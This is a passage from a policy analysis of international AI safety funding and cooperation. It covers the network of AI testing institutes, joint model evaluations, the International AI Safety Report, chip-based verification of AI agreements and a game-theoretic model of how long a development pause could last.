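At least £259 million of the £479 million, or 54%, is for national use. Nobody outside the government can divide the other £220 million between national and international use. No item is labelled as foreign grants or shared institutions, though AISI's money may pay for some of both. "National use" refers to the main purpose of the spending, which can also benefit other countries. For example, an early warning of an outbreak would help Britain's neighbours too.

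The £27 million Alignment Project is both domestic work and international cooperation, since it has foreign funders and supports researchers in eight countries. AISI hasn't published how much each country received, so the share that goes abroad is unknown. Even if all the money went abroad, it would equal only about 6% of the new British security money.

Canada is the only contributor with a published national figure. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that C$1 million from the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute will support four projects at Canadian universities. Each gets C$165,000 for a year and may get a second year. The C$1 million is 2% of the C$50 million that the Canadian government promised the institute. The funding counts as international because the projects are part of a British-led programme that gives the researchers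 computing and expert advice, but the grants stay in Canada.

The European Union and the United States publish no comparable split. EU research grants often support teams from several member states, so any split would depend on whether an EU payment to a laboratory in Paris counts as international. In the United States, a single $10 million ceiling covers both the testing centre's foreign work and its domestic testing.

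### The network of AI institutes

The main forum for cooperation between government testers has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year.

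China isn't a member. Germany may want a larger role, since its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute that will work with other countries on common standards. But Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government hasn't settled many basic questions about the institute, and in September four cities were still competing to host it.

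The network has no published budget. Longterm Wiki reports that its launch brought more than $11 million in pledges, including $7.2 million from South Korea for research on AI-generated content and $3 million from the Knight Foundation, an American charity. This money was for research, so it doesn't show what the network costs to run. Members also help each other in ways that no budget records. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help.

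Most of the network's output is advice on how to test models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some basic principles that the members agreed on in February 2026. Testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. Two institutes can get different scores from the same model because one wrote better instructions or allowed more attempts, so governments can't rely on each other's results until their testers handle such choices in the same way.

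The network completed its first full guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It covers choosing tests, getting a model's best performance and keeping results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members also published separate papers on harder questions. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous test data and ways to bypass safeguards. France's institute advised testers with little money to ask first what decision a test could change, and to start with a quick version.

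### The joint tests

Members have also tested models together three times. The first test was a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested an open-weight model from Meta using software that two of them had developed.

In early 2025 the whole network took part in a second exercise on languages and cyber security. For the language part, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. Human reviewers and AI graders also disagreed about some answers. Cooperation clearly helps here, because a British institute would struggle to judge by itself whether an answer in Kiswahili was dangerous or badly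 translated.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led one part, which examined fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others judged their behaviour, and then people reviewed the results. The reviewers could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them, so their agreement with those verdicts is weaker evidence than if they had judged independently. Britain led the other part, on cyber security. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) says that the main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to score these particular models.

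*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the United States didn't take part in the third exercise, and found no later joint test by November 2026. AI agents improved greatly in the 16 months after that exercise. The British and American institutes kept working together, for example on the Chinese model Kimi K3, but their work gives the other eight members no practice in testing current models.

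### The International AI Safety Report

The clearest example of a shared institution is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies comments on drafts. The writers have full control of the text. The report contains no policy recommendations, so a government can take part without accepting anyone else's policies.

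That probably makes it easier for rivals to join. The United States and China both contributed to the interim report of May 2024, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition's list of countries and bodies includes China but not the United States.

The report seems cheap to produce. In 2026, its secretariat had nine people at AISI and five at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. If all nine at AISI worked on it full-time and cost £250,000 each a year, including overheads, AISI would spend £2.25 million a year on them, less than 4% of its budget before the increase. In return, every government gets a review of the evidence that it would otherwise have to commission itself. The review can't replace testing, however, because it depends on what other researchers have already found.

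The report's future depends heavily on Britain. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, identified three possible permanent hosts, each with drawbacks. The network of institutes was a natural choice but had an uncertain future. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had done similar work well but was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council was less politically contentious but had weaker funding. In February 2026, AISI and Mila were still running the report.

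### Should the money stay at home?

Secrecy is a good reason to do some work at home. A vulnerability centre that finds a weakness in a British power station shouldn't tell nine other governments before the owner has fixed it. National programmes also have clearer accountability, because Parliament can question a British minister about the centre, while no parliament oversees the network.

They can also move faster. The network took 20 months from its launch to produce its first full guide. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete would have doubled more than four times in that period.

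A country that relies on others may also lose their help. The American testing centre stopped publishing most of its results in mid-2026, and foreign governments had no say. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026) describes European wariness of depending on American AI as "a legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry". But a national institute doesn't make a country independent, since even AISI relies on the goodwill of mostly American developers.

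The best argument for international cooperation is that a country's safeguards apply only within its borders. If Britain required DNA companies to screen their orders, a buyer could still try a company in a country with no such rule. A virus made there could reach Britain within days. Money spent helping that country screen orders might then protect British people better than money spent on a second check at home.

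Cooperation can also avoid duplicated work. Suppose a set of biology tests costs £1 million to develop and £100,000 to run on a new model. Ten institutes working separately would spend £11 million. If they developed the tests together and each ran them, the total would be £2 million. If one institute ran them for everyone, the total would be £1.1 million, but its mistakes would mislead all ten governments. Having three institutes run the tests would cost £1.3 million and give each government two independent checks.

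Sharing makes most sense for test methods, reviews of evidence and other work that stays just as useful when other countries see it. Information about the weaknesses of a particular power station or government network is better kept within the country. Deciding what to share is harder when the other country is a rival.

### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. Their main achievement by early 2025 was a November 2024 agreement that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

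Countries have helped their rivals to be safer before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The Americans benefited too, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways in which joint AI safety research could go wrong. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw. They then apply these to four kinds of research:

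| Research | Main danger | Safer approach |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to check compliance with an agreement | Inspectors learn about chips or security systems; a partner plants a flaw that lets it cheat | Check only agreed facts; develop the tools in public |
| Shared procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents | A country pushes for rules that favour its own companies | Write down what everyone already knows |
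| Shared computers and software | A partner uses them to build stronger or harmful AI | Share testing software instead of computing power |
| Tests of models | Methods for getting the best performance also improve a rival's models | Test for bias or false answers, not hacking or weapons |

They judge the first two kinds easier for rivals to share than the last two. Tests are a problem because a good tester has to bring out everything a model can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A test of whether AI could attack the electricity grid might also require detailed knowledge of the grid.

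These are expert judgements about danger, and Bucknall and colleagues don't estimate how much each kind of research would help. The easiest research to share may also be the least valuable. For example, a standard form for reporting incidents carries almost no risk, while joint work on detecting AI-designed pathogens is harder to arrange but might save far more lives.

### How could countries check an agreement?

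If two rivals agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would show its best models and chips to foreign inspectors. Verification researchers are trying to solve this problem.

Most proposals focus on compute, which every frontier developer needs in large amounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a process similar to an audit, in which a country declares its large computing clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors check a series of claims, and if all of them are true, no large amount of compute is left for a forbidden project. Counting compute is less intrusive than inspecting algorithms, which are easier to copy and harder to count.

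*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into separate tasks. Inspectors have to locate the chips, make sure that known chips aren't running a large training job, and confirm that safety test results are genuine.

Features built into the chips could help with all three. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip could also help confirm a safety test by reporting a fingerprint of the model it is running, much as chips do for software in confidential computing. If the fingerprint matched that of the model the inspectors tested, it would show that the developer hasn't switched models, without revealing the weights.

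Checking what a chip has been used for is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with four steps:

1. During training, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their stored fingerprints.
4. The developer shows that its declared training would have produced those fingerprints, by repeating short parts of it on a computer that both sides trust.

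Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer used 5% of its chips for a secret project, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips. If it used only 1%, the same sample would have a 45% chance, and inspectors would need about 300 chips to reach 95%. These numbers are nearly the same whether the developer has 100,000 chips or a million.

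The weak point is that inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Unless someone tracks chips from the factory onwards, a country could build a secret data centre. Bucknall and colleagues also describe the hardware methods as immature and note that an owner who controls a chip may tamper with it. They suggest adding simpler checks, such as inspecting some chip shipments.

Joint development would make the tools easier to trust, since neither side would accept a chip feature that the other had designed in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly worked together during the Cold War on ways to measure each other's nuclear tests. A later treaty on observation flights let countries photograph each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. AI inspectors would need similar limits on what they can see.

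### Why the checks get harder over time

Even a good inspection system might not work for long, because countries would probably keep building data centres during a pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, while their compute doubles every six months.

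If the follower secretly broke the agreement at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. A year into the pause it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have many more chips to cheat with. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time. The gap between the two countries' AI looks the same throughout the pause, so it would be a poor guide to how safe the agreement is.

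Gan then works out how much monitoring would be enough. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, the two countries go back to racing, so the expected payoff from cheating is

*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2.

This equals 2.5 when *q* is about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would probably miss it. A government that fears being overtaken may want a higher chance of detection, since about two out of three attempts to cheat would still succeed.

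As the time for a response gets shorter, inspectors must be able to detect cheating at a higher rate to keep *q* at 32%. The required rate rises from 0.032 per month at the start to 0.067 after two years. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0). At the cost Gan assumes, the highest rate this can fund is 0.056 per month. The required rate passes this limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost.

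| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The cost also leaves out any secrets that inspectors might learn, which may worry governments more than the money. When Gan used the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario on which the model is based, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would find a race so dangerous that it would rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart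 wouldn't deter anyone.

The benefit of a pause also depends on what happens afterwards. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% after a joint two-year pause. The 7% figure is based on the assumption that when the first country completes the transition to AI better than top human experts, the danger from the other country's AI also ends. If the other country's development remains dangerous until it completes the transition too, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

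Gan's results still suggest where research money could help. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring adds about a year to the agreement, and governments could fund research into cheaper monitoring long before they agree to anything. Spending on protecting AI secrets at home could also make an international agreement easier to keep. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and halving the rate at which they spread would give the leader 14.9 months to respond at the start instead of 12.

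### Does money follow the governments' positions?

Britain has made the most ambitious proposal. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will try to get agreed during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

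AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The announcement mentions £500 million from the Budget and £200 million from an earlier spending review, mainly for testing AI and for cyber defence, but gives no figure for the compact. Unless AISI gets extra money for this work, lending experts to other governments will leave it with fewer people to test models at home.

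Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. If the talks fail, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on *Politico*'s coverage, says that internal disagreements and a tight timetable will make agreement very difficult.

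The United States supports cooperation on its own terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American centre takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". That last aim would make it hard to admit China. However, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two countries began a separate dialogue around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September. Such talks cost almost nothing, so a lack of funding is weak evidence that they aren't serious, but inspections would need a substantial budget.

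The European Union relies more on its own binding law, though it also takes part in the network and its joint tests. Its known spending follows the same pattern, with €9 million in contracts to help the AI Office enforce that law.

China's official position is harder to connect to money, because the government publishes no budget for this work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, calls for comparable safety tests, ways to check that developers keep their commitments, and joint reporting of incidents, all of which resemble parts of the British proposal. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as from European universities, but the report says it doesn't represent any country's position.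 It also leaves out military AI, which may be what rival governments most want to check.

Burnham's proposal and the Chinese-led report both depend on outsiders' ability to check what developers do. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on such checks relatively safe for rivals to share, and in Gan's model, cheaper checks make an agreement last longer. Yet none of the four governments has published a budget for developing such checks jointly. A fund as large as the Alignment Project would cost £27 million, about a twentieth of what Britain has just committed to AI security.
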